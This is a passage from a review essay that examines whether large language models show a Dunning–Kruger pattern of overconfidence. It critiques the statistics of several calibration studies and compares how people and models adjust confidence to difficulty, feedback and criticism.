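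If everyone leans toward the default equally, people's guesses should rise in a straight line with their performance. If weak performers have an extra problem, because a lack of skill also makes them less sensitive to how they are doing, the line should be flatter at the bottom than at the top, or the guesses more scattered there. Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for both signs in a sample of the general public and, as Magnus and Peresetsky report, found much less evidence for the Dunning–Kruger effect than the original studies had. Dunning has criticized what appears to be the same study for asking people to rate their intelligence from 1 to 25 and then converting the ratings to IQs between 40 and 160, although few people who give themselves a 1 can believe they have an IQ of 40.

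Even the critics think some overconfidence among the unskilled has a psychological cause. McIntosh and colleagues make an exception for people who follow a wrong rule, as in Dunning's example of compound interest. Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles lead people into the same kind of mistake, whereas someone who runs out of time on a grid of shapes probably knows they are guessing. This may be why a short lesson lowered the weakest students' estimates of their card-puzzle scores, a drop that regression to the mean can't explain.

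## Does the pattern in AI models survive correction for noise?

Researchers can remove some kinds of noise more easily from studies of models than from studies of people, because a model can answer thousands of questions, while a student takes an exam once and a few lucky guesses can change the result. If a model gets 75% of 6,000 questions right but reports 95% confidence, luck can't explain the gap, since it accounts for only about one percentage point in either direction.

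Asking more questions doesn't fix two remaining problems. A model's confidence may rise too slowly as its accuracy rises, which produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern whatever the cause. Researchers may also compare numbers that don't measure confidence and accuracy.

### Confidence in 37 programming languages

In *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, Singh and colleagues gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with 90 to 1,000 questions per language. They measured both *absolute confidence*, where the model rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1, and *relative confidence*, where it saw two questions at a time and picked the one it was more confident of answering. They turned these choices into a score for each question using Elo and TrueSkill, which rate chess players and video gamers from their wins and losses.

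Their graphs show the familiar pattern. Weak models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Overconfidence was also higher in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python and JavaScript.

However, the correlations in the paper don't test this pattern, because they use absolute minus relative confidence, as in the experiment with specialized models, rather than confidence minus accuracy. The gap between absolute and relative confidence rose with accuracy (correlation 0.64). If it measured overestimation, the models would have overestimated themselves most where they did best, the opposite of the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

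Even a perfectly calibrated model could produce this result. Suppose a model gets 90% of Python questions and 40% of COBOL questions right, and its absolute confidence matches those rates. If its relative confidence averages 50% in both languages, absolute minus relative confidence is +40 points in Python and −10 in COBOL, so the difference rises with accuracy.

Relative confidence can't replace accuracy in this calculation, because the researchers rescaled it so that the lowest-rated question scores 0 and the highest-rated scores 1. Even a model that answered every question correctly would have a question at 0. The scores rank questions by the model's confidence but don't estimate how many it will get right. The rescaling also undermines the argument that strong models are underconfident, which relies on their accuracy being higher than their relative confidence. If relative scores average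 near the middle of the scale, any model with high accuracy will show this gap.

The paper gives separate results for languages and for models, but the two sets of correlations and p-values are identical to the last digit. The p-value for the correlation of 0.64 is 0.00002, which is correct for 37 languages. The same correlation across six models would have a p-value of about 0.17, which is not statistically significant. The results for models therefore appear to be a copy of the results for languages.

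Singh and colleagues also treated repeated answers from the same model as if they came from different participants, and reported the strongest effect in this setup. But copies of one model have the same skill, so their scores differ only by luck. Even if the measure were valid, an effect between such copies would support the statistical explanation.

Subtracting accuracy from confidence would have been a better way to measure overestimation, but the result would still have been inconclusive because accuracy would be part of both quantities in the correlation. If confidence and accuracy were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between accuracy and overestimation would be −1/√2, or about −0.71.

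The remaining evidence is the graphs. Luck probably didn't produce their pattern across all the languages, since it can change a score by about 10 points on 90 questions and about 3 points on 1,000. But the graphs can't show why confidence fell less than accuracy in the languages that the models handled badly.

### When the gap is accuracy upside down

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for 24,000 trials in total. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

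| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 80.9% | +18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 75.4% | +10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.9% | 70.9% | +27.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 95.7% | 23.3% | +72.4 |

Ghosh and Panday conclude that the least accurate models were the most overconfident. But three of the four models gave nearly the same confidence, between 96% and 99.5%, while their accuracy ranged from 23% to 81%. If all three had said "98%" every time, their confidence would have exceeded their accuracy by 17, 27 and 75 points, close to the real gaps. The differences in overconfidence between these three models therefore almost entirely reflect their differences in accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also less overconfident.

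The result for Kimi K2 is probably wrong. The model scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose among four ways to continue a passage. Random guessing would score about 25%, and with 1,500 questions, luck would rarely change that score by more than two or three points. The most likely explanation is that the researchers' software misread the model's answers or marked correct ones wrong.

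Ghosh and Panday also report standard deviations for confidence that are too large for a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings average 99.5, so their standard deviation can be at most about 7, but the reported figure is 16.1. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the maximum is about 35 and the reported figure is 41.0. Either some ratings were outside the scale or there was a mistake in the calculation. Ghosh and Panday cite Claude's high standard deviation as a sign that it adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, but Claude was more confident on the trivia benchmark, where it got 46% right, than on HellaSwag, where it got 83% right.

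Marking errors can create a Dunning–Kruger pattern by themselves. Suppose two models both answer 80% of the questions correctly and report 90% confidence. If the marking software marks a tenth of one model's correct answers as wrong and half of the other's, they will score 72% and 40%, and appear overconfident by 18 and 50 points. Asking more questions reduces the effect of bad luck but not of this error, which always makes a model look more overconfident.

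Marking errors can be this large. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) checked an automatic marker against human judgments and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. It often failed when a model gave the correct answer inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the marker, Mistral 7B's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 43% to 56%.

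### Comparing models on the same questions

The pattern between models also appears in data without these problems. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They excluded replies that their software couldn't read and kept only the 86 puzzles that every model had answered. Seven models averaged 37% correct with 78% confidence, while the other four got 96% right with 94% confidence. Luck might change a score on 86 puzzles by 10 points, but the weaker models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 41 points.

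In this comparison, confidence rose by about 16 points while accuracy rose by 59. This is consistent with the nearly flat line that the noise-plus-bias account predicts. But the account was developed for people, who may share a similar default. Models from different developers are trained differently, so each could have its own default.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* reports an even stronger pattern among 12 models. The four least accurate overestimated themselves by 30 to 34 points, while four of the five most accurate underestimated themselves by 3 to 11. Confidence tended to *fall* as accuracy rose. The clearest examples are pairs of models of different sizes from the same family:

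| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +31.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 |

Random noise around a shared default can make confidence rise too slowly, but it shouldn't make better performers less confident. The larger models here seem to have had a lower default. But when Michael and colleagues asked two Llama 3.1 models to predict how long people would live, the larger one was more accurate and also more overconfident (18 points, compared with 11 for the smaller one).

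### Declining to answer isn't underconfidence

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025), the largest study of this kind in several languages, found that smaller models gave a definite answer more often than larger ones. It tested nine models on 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. Most prompts were everyday questions, such as "Is this true?", in the language of the claim. Human annotators sorted the replies into "true", "false" and "other", counting hedged answers such as "probably" as "other".

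Qazi and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the share of claims on which it gave a definite verdict. Llama-2 7B gave one on up to 88% of claims, but only about 60% of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o's verdicts were right up to 89% of the time, but it sometimes gave one on fewer than 40% of claims. The researchers compared these numbers and described the small models as overestimating their abilities and the large ones as underestimating them.

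But the share of questions a model answers is not its estimate of how many it will get right. Suppose a model knows whether 40 of 100 claims are true and has no idea about the other 60. If it answers the 40 and declines the rest, it has judged its own knowledge perfectly. Yet this measure would show it underestimating itself by 60 points, because it answered 40% of the claims and got 100% of those right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) later described the smaller models as having "higher expressed confidence", although they were never asked in the study how confident they were.

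The results do show that small models were more willing than larger ones to give verdicts they got wrong. Most models also did worse on claims about poorer countries (the "Global South") than about richer ones. On the claims about poorer countries, the rate of definite verdicts fell by 22% to 28% in most of the larger models but only by about 12% in Llama-2 7B and 13B. The larger models therefore became more cautious when the claims were less familiar.

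A model can be accurate without hedging often. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, gave a definite verdict on 72% of claims, and 84% of those verdicts were correct. Qazi and colleagues tested it only with a prompt that told it to act as a professional fact-checker, so its results can be compared only with other models' results on that prompt.

### A test with no luck in the scores

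To test whether confidence responds properly to difficulty, researchers need to know how difficult each question really is. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, their test about age at death, for this purpose. The test gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model then guesses the age at death and estimates how likely that guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

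Nobody has to wait for the person to die. US government life tables give the chance that someone who reaches a certain age will die at that age. For a guess *k* and a permitted error of *r* years, the chance of being right is

the sum, over every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*, of (chance of reaching age *i*) × (chance of dying at age *i* after reaching it)

For example, if an 80-year-old has a 6% chance of dying at 80, and those who reach 81 have a 7% chance of dying at 81, the 80-year-old's chance of dying at 81 is 0.94 × 0.07, or about 6.6%. Adding these chances for all the permitted ages gives the true probability that the guess is right.

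Each guess therefore gets a probability as its score instead of a hit or a miss, so luck can't produce regression to the mean. The researchers also set the difficulty themselves, so they don't have to identify hard questions by which ones the models got wrong.

The hard–easy effect remained after the correction for noise. From the one-year questions to the 20-year ones, the models' true chance of being right rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, but their confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%. That is an increase of 0.56 percentage points in confidence for each point increase in the true chance. If the relationship is a straight line, the models are overconfident when their chance of being right is below about 66% and underconfident when it is higher.

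Random errors in *confidence* could still contribute, because errors near the bottom of the scale have more room to go up than down. But to raise an average of 9.6% to 34.2%, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 95 points, and nearly two-thirds of the answers would be 0% or 100%. The models' rounding can't explain the effect either, because rounding to the nearest five changes an answer by at most 2.5 points.

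Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty, which they defined as one minus the best possible chance of being right. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of about 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slopes differed widely between models.

| Model | Type | Confidence | True chance of being right | Slope |
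|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| GPT-o3 | reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.78 |
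| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |

The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. So if a question becomes 10 points harder, the gap grows by about 2 points in a typical reasoning model and 7 in a typical chat model. Stated confidence correlated with the true chance of being right at 0.94 in reasoning models and 0.48 in chat models.

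Almost all of the models made guesses of similar quality, so differences in skill at the task can't explain the differences in slope. This doesn't refute the dual-burden account, because guessing and judging the guess take different knowledge here. A model could know roughly when most people die, which it needs to make a good guess, without knowing how much the age of death varies, which it needs to judge how confident to be.

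Some models may also have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had an AI judge look for specific table values in the models' reasoning. The judge found strong evidence of memorization in about 71% of responses from both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% from GPT-o3, but in almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models. When the researchers kept only the responses with no sign of memorization, the slopes were 0.18 and 0.26 for the Claude Sonnet models, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.99 for Claude Haiku 3. Memorization therefore doesn't account for the whole difference between reasoning and chat models.

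Michael and colleagues explain the hard–easy effect by saying that "confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy" and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. They consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the same effect in people. But LifeEval rules out the version of this explanation that depends on luck in the scores. The remaining version is that models only weakly detect how difficult a question is, so their confidence stays close to a default level. Testing this requires evidence from inside the models, because it is a claim about how they arrive at their confidence.

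The slope therefore remains after correction for noise in measured performance. The arithmetic does not guarantee such a slope, since DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 3 answered the same questions on the same scale and had slopes near 0 and 1.

### How much overconfidence is left on average

LifeEval is also a good test of average overconfidence because the true chance of being right averaged a little over 50%, so random errors at the two ends of the scale should roughly cancel out. Chat models were still 13.7 points too confident on average, which random error alone can't explain. Reasoning models were 0.7 points underconfident.

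The same models had very different levels of overconfidence on other questions. All but Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on school science questions and SAT reading passages. GPT-o3, which was almost perfectly calibrated on average in LifeEval, got 98% of the reading questions right, but its average confidence was only 76%.

Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident on LifeEval but extremely overconfident on HaluEval, a test in which the researchers supplied the answers and told the models that the answers were their own. About half the answers were deliberately false, but Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in them averaged 96%, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

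The overall figures of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy therefore depend on the mix of questions. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they found overconfidence partly because some questions were hard enough to produce it. They also suggest two causes other than noise: models can't identify what relevant information they are missing, and training on human ratings may reward confident answers. Some models really are overconfident on some tasks, but a single average can't show how overconfident a model is in general.

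### Do weaker models judge their answers less well?

According to the dual-burden account, a model that is bad at a task should also be bad at telling which of its answers are right. The clinical study seems to fit this. Llama-3-70B was 5.9 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, while Llama-3-8B was 0.6 points less confident in its right ones. But researchers need to adjust such figures for performance before using them to test the account.

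In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) did this with meta-d′, the measure McIntosh and colleagues had used with people. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three tasks with two possible answers: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

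| Task | Model | Performance (d′) | Discrimination (AUROC) | Efficiency (meta-d′/d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
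| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Discrimination closely followed performance, with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the easiest task to 0.57 on the hardest, but its efficiency stayed at around 0.7. GPT-5's efficiency also didn't differ significantly between tasks. When these two models did worse, their confidence became less informative because they had less information to use, not because they used it less well.

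Mistral's results are closer to what a strong version of the dual-burden account predicts. Its efficiency fell from 0.90 on the easiest task to 0.77 and 0.69 on the others. But one model out of three is not much evidence, and the efficiency ratio partly depends on performance and on how someone uses the confidence scale. Servajean and Servajean used a scale from 1 to 5 instead of percentages, so their results don't show whether confidence was too high.

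Most questions that people ask chatbots don't have two possible answers. Cacioli argues that meta-d′ doesn't work for open-ended questions, because there is no choice between two options from which to calculate d′. An alternative is to measure how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once we know the confidence:

(information that confidence gives about correctness) ÷ (uncertainty about correctness)

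Suppose a model gives equal numbers of high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and 80% of the high-confidence answers and 20% of the low-confidence answers are right. Its confidence then removes 28% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right.

Cacioli applied this measure to the token probabilities of four small open models, using 224,000 answers to factual questions. On one set of trivia questions, the share of uncertainty removed ranged from 15% in Gemma 2 9B, the most accurate model, to 30% in the base version of Llama 3 8B, the least accurate. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure across the four models was −0.80 on these questions and zero on a second set. Neither result suggests that less accurate models have less informative confidence, but four models are too few to establish the opposite.

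An earlier version of the study reported a perfect inverse correlation (−1.00), which disappeared when Cacioli corrected the marking errors. Faulty marking can therefore distort discrimination as well as the level and slope, and some errors remain.

Cacioli also raised the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Accuracy fell, but in three of the four models token probabilities remained about as informative as before. Performance can therefore get worse without harming discrimination. But raising the temperature doesn't remove knowledge from the model, so this isn't a direct test of the dual burden.

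A model's stated confidence can also be uninformative even when its token probabilities better indicate whether its answer is right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model typically reported more than 80% confidence, whether its answer was right or wrong. The models' token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often when the answer was right.

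Asking models about something other than confidence can bring out some of this information. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of tasks and then rate their confidence, the effort the task had taken, their ability to do it, and several other qualities. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model improved the AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 points, but this exaggerates the gain because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results.

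Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings across models of different sizes. A high effort rating may partly reflect that a task looks difficult, without showing which answers are wrong. But effort was still most often the best predictor of mistakes within individual areas such as coding and math. These models' confidence ratings therefore left out information about likely mistakes that the models could report when asked about effort.

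## Do people and models respond alike to the same tests?

Similar average overconfidence in people and language models is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different causes can produce the same error. Two thermometers might both read two degrees too high, one because it hangs near a heater and the other because its scale is misprinted. Moving both to another room would show that the causes differ. Similarly, a better test for people and models is to change the task and see whether confidence changes the same way in both.

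Most researchers have only done the easier part, which is to give people and models the same questions.

### Yes-or-no questions that neither had seen

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested five models on 10,000 new yes-or-no questions. To keep the models from answering from memory, they used rules of logic to derive the questions from facts in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. People recruited online each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000.

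| Respondent | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but far less overconfident. About 35% of their confidence ratings were exactly 50%, meaning they were only guessing. GPT-3.5 was as confident as GPT-4o but did worse than a coin toss, which suggests it kept making the same kind of mistake.

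When people were completely sure of an answer, they were right 81% of the time, much like GPT-4o at 80%. But as confidence fell, GPT-4o's accuracy fell much faster, by about 26 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, compared with about 5 points for people. At 90% confidence, people were right about 76% of the time and GPT-4o about 54%. People were slightly underconfident at 50% confidence, where they were right 54% of the time.

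Sun and colleagues call this a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect in models, while *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) calls the same result an "inverted" Dunning–Kruger effect. Neither label fits well, because this analysis compares answers given with high and low confidence, rather than strong and weak performers as the Dunning–Kruger pattern does.

People and models use the confidence scale differently. Erev and colleagues showed that random error in confidence ratings makes accuracy change less than confidence does, which is what happened in people. In GPT-4o, accuracy changed much more than confidence, because the model used only a few numbers near the top of the scale for answers that varied widely in accuracy. A model could have useful information about its chance of being right and still produce this result if it hardly ever gave a rating below 85%.

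Sun and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, though they didn't test it. A person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may realize that she knows little about Roman history, but a model has no way to tell what its training data left out. They found that people and models were unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between people's and models' average confidence in each question. This could come from different mechanisms, or people and models could just know different things.

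### Estimating a score before and after

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies. The first two involved predictions, and neither group was consistently more overconfident. In the first, 502 people predicted the winners of American football games, expecting to get 59% right and getting 61%. ChatGPT expected 67% and got 66%, while Google's Bard expected 66% and got 57%. In the second, people overestimated how many Oscar winners they would predict correctly, but Google's Gemini estimated its own score accurately on average. The chatbots made only 9 to 15 sets of predictions in each study, so their averages are uncertain.

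The other three studies are more useful because they measured how confidence changed. People and models did a few practice questions and saw the correct answers. They then estimated how many of the main questions they would get right, answered them without feedback, and estimated their score again. The tasks were to identify 20 quick sketches, answer 22 trivia questions, and answer 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether one sports team had better grades than another. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study. Each model did the sketch task 30 times and the other tasks 100 times.

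| Task | Respondent | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
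| 30 university questions | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Some of the models adjusted their estimates in the right direction at least once, so *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a press release from the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon, oversimplifies in reporting that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. Claude Haiku lowered its estimate both times and ended up closer to its score. Claude Sonnet raised its estimate both times, which was right for the trivia questions because it had started too low. ChatGPT and Gemini fit the press release's description better, since they never lowered their estimates, and Gemini's became much worse.

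People lowered their estimates in all three tasks. They did so even on the trivia questions, where their first estimate had been nearly right and their second was below the score of 11 they could expect from guessing. Doing a difficult task may simply make people less confident, which helps when they start out too optimistic. But they also seem to have learned something about their own performance. On the sketches, the typical distance between a person's estimate and score shrank from 2.95 to 2.36, although the average estimate fell by only 0.2. People who had estimated too high and people who had estimated too low must both have moved closer to their scores.

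Cash and colleagues suggest that people use the experience of answering, such as how hard it was to remember something, to judge how confident to be, and that chatbots have no such experience. If so, the mechanisms would differ, but this doesn't explain Claude Haiku's results.

Gemini's result on the sketches also shows why level and discrimination need separate tests. Over 30 attempts at the 20 sketches, it named fewer than one correctly on average but thought it had named 14. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did (AUROC 0.74 versus 0.79), though Gemini's figure is based on only about 28 right answers.

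Cash and colleagues also compared which questions people and models were overconfident about. Across the sketches, people's overconfidence correlated 0.91 with ChatGPT's. On the university questions, the correlations between people and the models ranged from 0.51 to 0.67, but on the trivia questions none was above 0.11. The researchers saw the high correlations as signs of similar thinking. However, overconfidence depends partly on accuracy, and the same sketches were hard for people and ChatGPT (their accuracy correlated 0.87). If both misidentify a badly drawn owl, both will be overconfident about it, even if they form their confidence in different ways. The similarity disappeared on the trivia questions, where different items were hard for people and models.

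### Comparisons that use different measures

Xu and colleagues found that models respond less to difficulty than people do. But they couldn't get the questions that Moore and Healy had given people in 2008, so they gave models other science questions and compared the results with the old human data. Differences between the questions could explain part of how much less the models responded.

The experiments in which models played experts and laypeople had no human comparison. A person playing a doctor would probably sound more confident about medicine too. The difference between people and models would be more informative if it also appeared when neither was playing a role.

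In *Do large language models Dunning-Kruger?*, Buchanan and Maxwell studied how well people and models judge the connections between words. In one version, people saw a pair such as LOST and FOUND and estimated how many of 100 college students would say the second word after hearing the first. People's estimates were too high for weakly related pairs and rose too slowly as the real connection got stronger. Estimates from models in the BERT family, which predict missing words in a text, were higher still and hardly rose, or even fell.

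However, Buchanan and Maxwell took the probability each model assigned to the second word and rescaled it to match the human measures, rather than having the models make estimates. The apparent overestimation therefore depends partly on the rescaling. The task also concerns other people's associations rather than one's own accuracy. The result shows that this measure of word probability behaves differently from human judgment, but it is weak evidence about overconfidence in modern chatbots.

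People and models can show similar results even when their confidence is measured differently. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, researchers asked neuroscientists and models to choose between paired research abstracts. Both were more accurate when they were more confident. But the neuroscientists rated their own confidence, while the researchers calculated each model's confidence from the difference in how well it predicted the text of the two abstracts. In both groups, confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but many different mechanisms could produce that similarity.

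### Estimating without answering

Xu and colleagues also changed how models stated their confidence. In one condition, a model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In another, it only estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, and the researchers collected its answers separately. They also tried the usual method of asking for an answer and a confidence rating together.

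Averaged over nine sets of science questions, the expected calibration error in percentage points was:

| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

(These averages come from the paper's individual results. Its own column of averages has the figures for Claude and GPT-4o the wrong way round.)

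The last two columns make the fairest comparison because both use sets of ten questions. All three models did better overall without answering, and the gain was largest on hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's error was 31 points after answering and 16 without. On easy questions, not answering often made the models underconfident, and Claude's error on college biology rose from 8 points to 17.

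The effect was even larger on 100 short factual questions without answer options. GPT-4o got 36% right in both conditions. It estimated 78% after answering and 25% without answering, so it went from extreme overconfidence to underconfidence. (The paper also reports a calibration error of 6 points for the second condition. That can't be correct if the averages are, because the error can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between average confidence and accuracy.)

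Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes up so much of the model's processing that it defaults to a typical confidence level, but they acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism. Dunning's best-answer explanation of overconfidence would predict the same drop.

In Cash and colleagues' study, people gave higher estimates before the task than after it, while ChatGPT and Gemini did the reverse. Together with Xu and colleagues' results, this suggests that answering tends to raise many models' estimates and lower people's. But the people hadn't seen the questions when they made their first estimate, whereas Xu and colleagues' models had. Someone who expected an easier quiz may lower their estimate after reading the questions, before answering any of them.

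### Considering alternatives and reasoning for longer

Asking people for contradicting reasons or missing information reduced overconfidence in some of Koriat and colleagues' and Walters and colleagues' experiments.

The closest equivalent in Xu and colleagues' experiments was to ask a model for several possible answers, with a probability for each. Compared with asking for one answer and a confidence level, this cut the average calibration error from 33 points to 16 in Claude 3 Sonnet and from 27 to 17 in Llama 3 70B, but only from 23 to 22 in GPT-4o. The improvement fits the idea that models, like people, neglect alternatives. It could also have a simpler cause, because a model that divides 100% among several answers has less left to give its first choice, even if it learns nothing by considering the others.

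When Guan and colleagues told a model that there might be other solutions, it found more of them but remained almost as overconfident. In one study by Walters and colleagues, people who considered alternatives became more accurate but no less confident. The tasks were so different that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help models either. In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test, reasoning models had a much weaker hard–easy effect than chat models, and extended reasoning reduced calibration error on Guan and colleagues' search problems. But in Sun and colleagues' study, the reasoning model o1 was as confident as GPT-4o (95% compared with 94%), and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller because it got more answers right.

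Lacombe and colleagues got the opposite result from Michael and colleagues, according to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. When Lacombe's team let models reason for longer, the models' accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high, so they became more overconfident.

These studies may disagree because they changed different things. Michael and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models that had different training, so the training could have improved calibration even if the extra reasoning did not. Lacombe and colleagues changed how much reasoning the models could do. How models use the extra time may also matter. Koriat and colleagues found that writing down another reason *for* an answer didn't improve people's calibration, and longer reasoning may not help if a model uses it to defend its first idea. None of these studies tested that explanation or gave people extra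 time on the same problems.

### Learning from feedback

The effect of feedback on people depends on whether they can use it. Seeing tests on which others had done better did little to help Kruger and Dunning's weakest students judge their own performance, but a lesson in solving the problems helped much more.

Gemini's prediction on the sketch task suggests that models can fail to adjust to even direct feedback. Gemini had just seen the correct answers to five practice drawings. If it did as badly on those as on the main task, it had got almost all of them wrong, but it predicted that it would name 10 of the next 20. People in the same study predicted 13.1 on average and scored 12.4.

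Cash and colleagues gave everyone the practice answers. Without a group that didn't see them, we can't tell how much this feedback changed anyone's estimate. Gemini was also so bad at recognizing the drawings that its trouble with feedback may not extend to ordinary questions.

### Defending an answer and giving in to criticism

Chatbots often stick to their first answers, but they also give in easily when someone disagrees. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested these two seemingly contradictory tendencies.

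In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers recorded its token probability for the answer, recalibrated to match its accuracy. They then asked for a final choice and varied three things:

- whether the model could see its first answer
- whether advice from another AI agreed with that answer, disagreed with it or was missing
- how accurate the adviser supposedly was, from 50% to 100%

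The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answers and accuracy. They could also ask the model to decide again with no memory of its first decision, which is impossible with people.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When Gemma received no advice, seeing its answer made it overconfident by 21 points, even though the answer gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy.

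To check whether the model was just copying its earlier answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was not just copying. When they told the model that the earlier answer had come from a different AI, the effect disappeared, and it changed the answer about a third of the time whether or not that answer was visible. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own.

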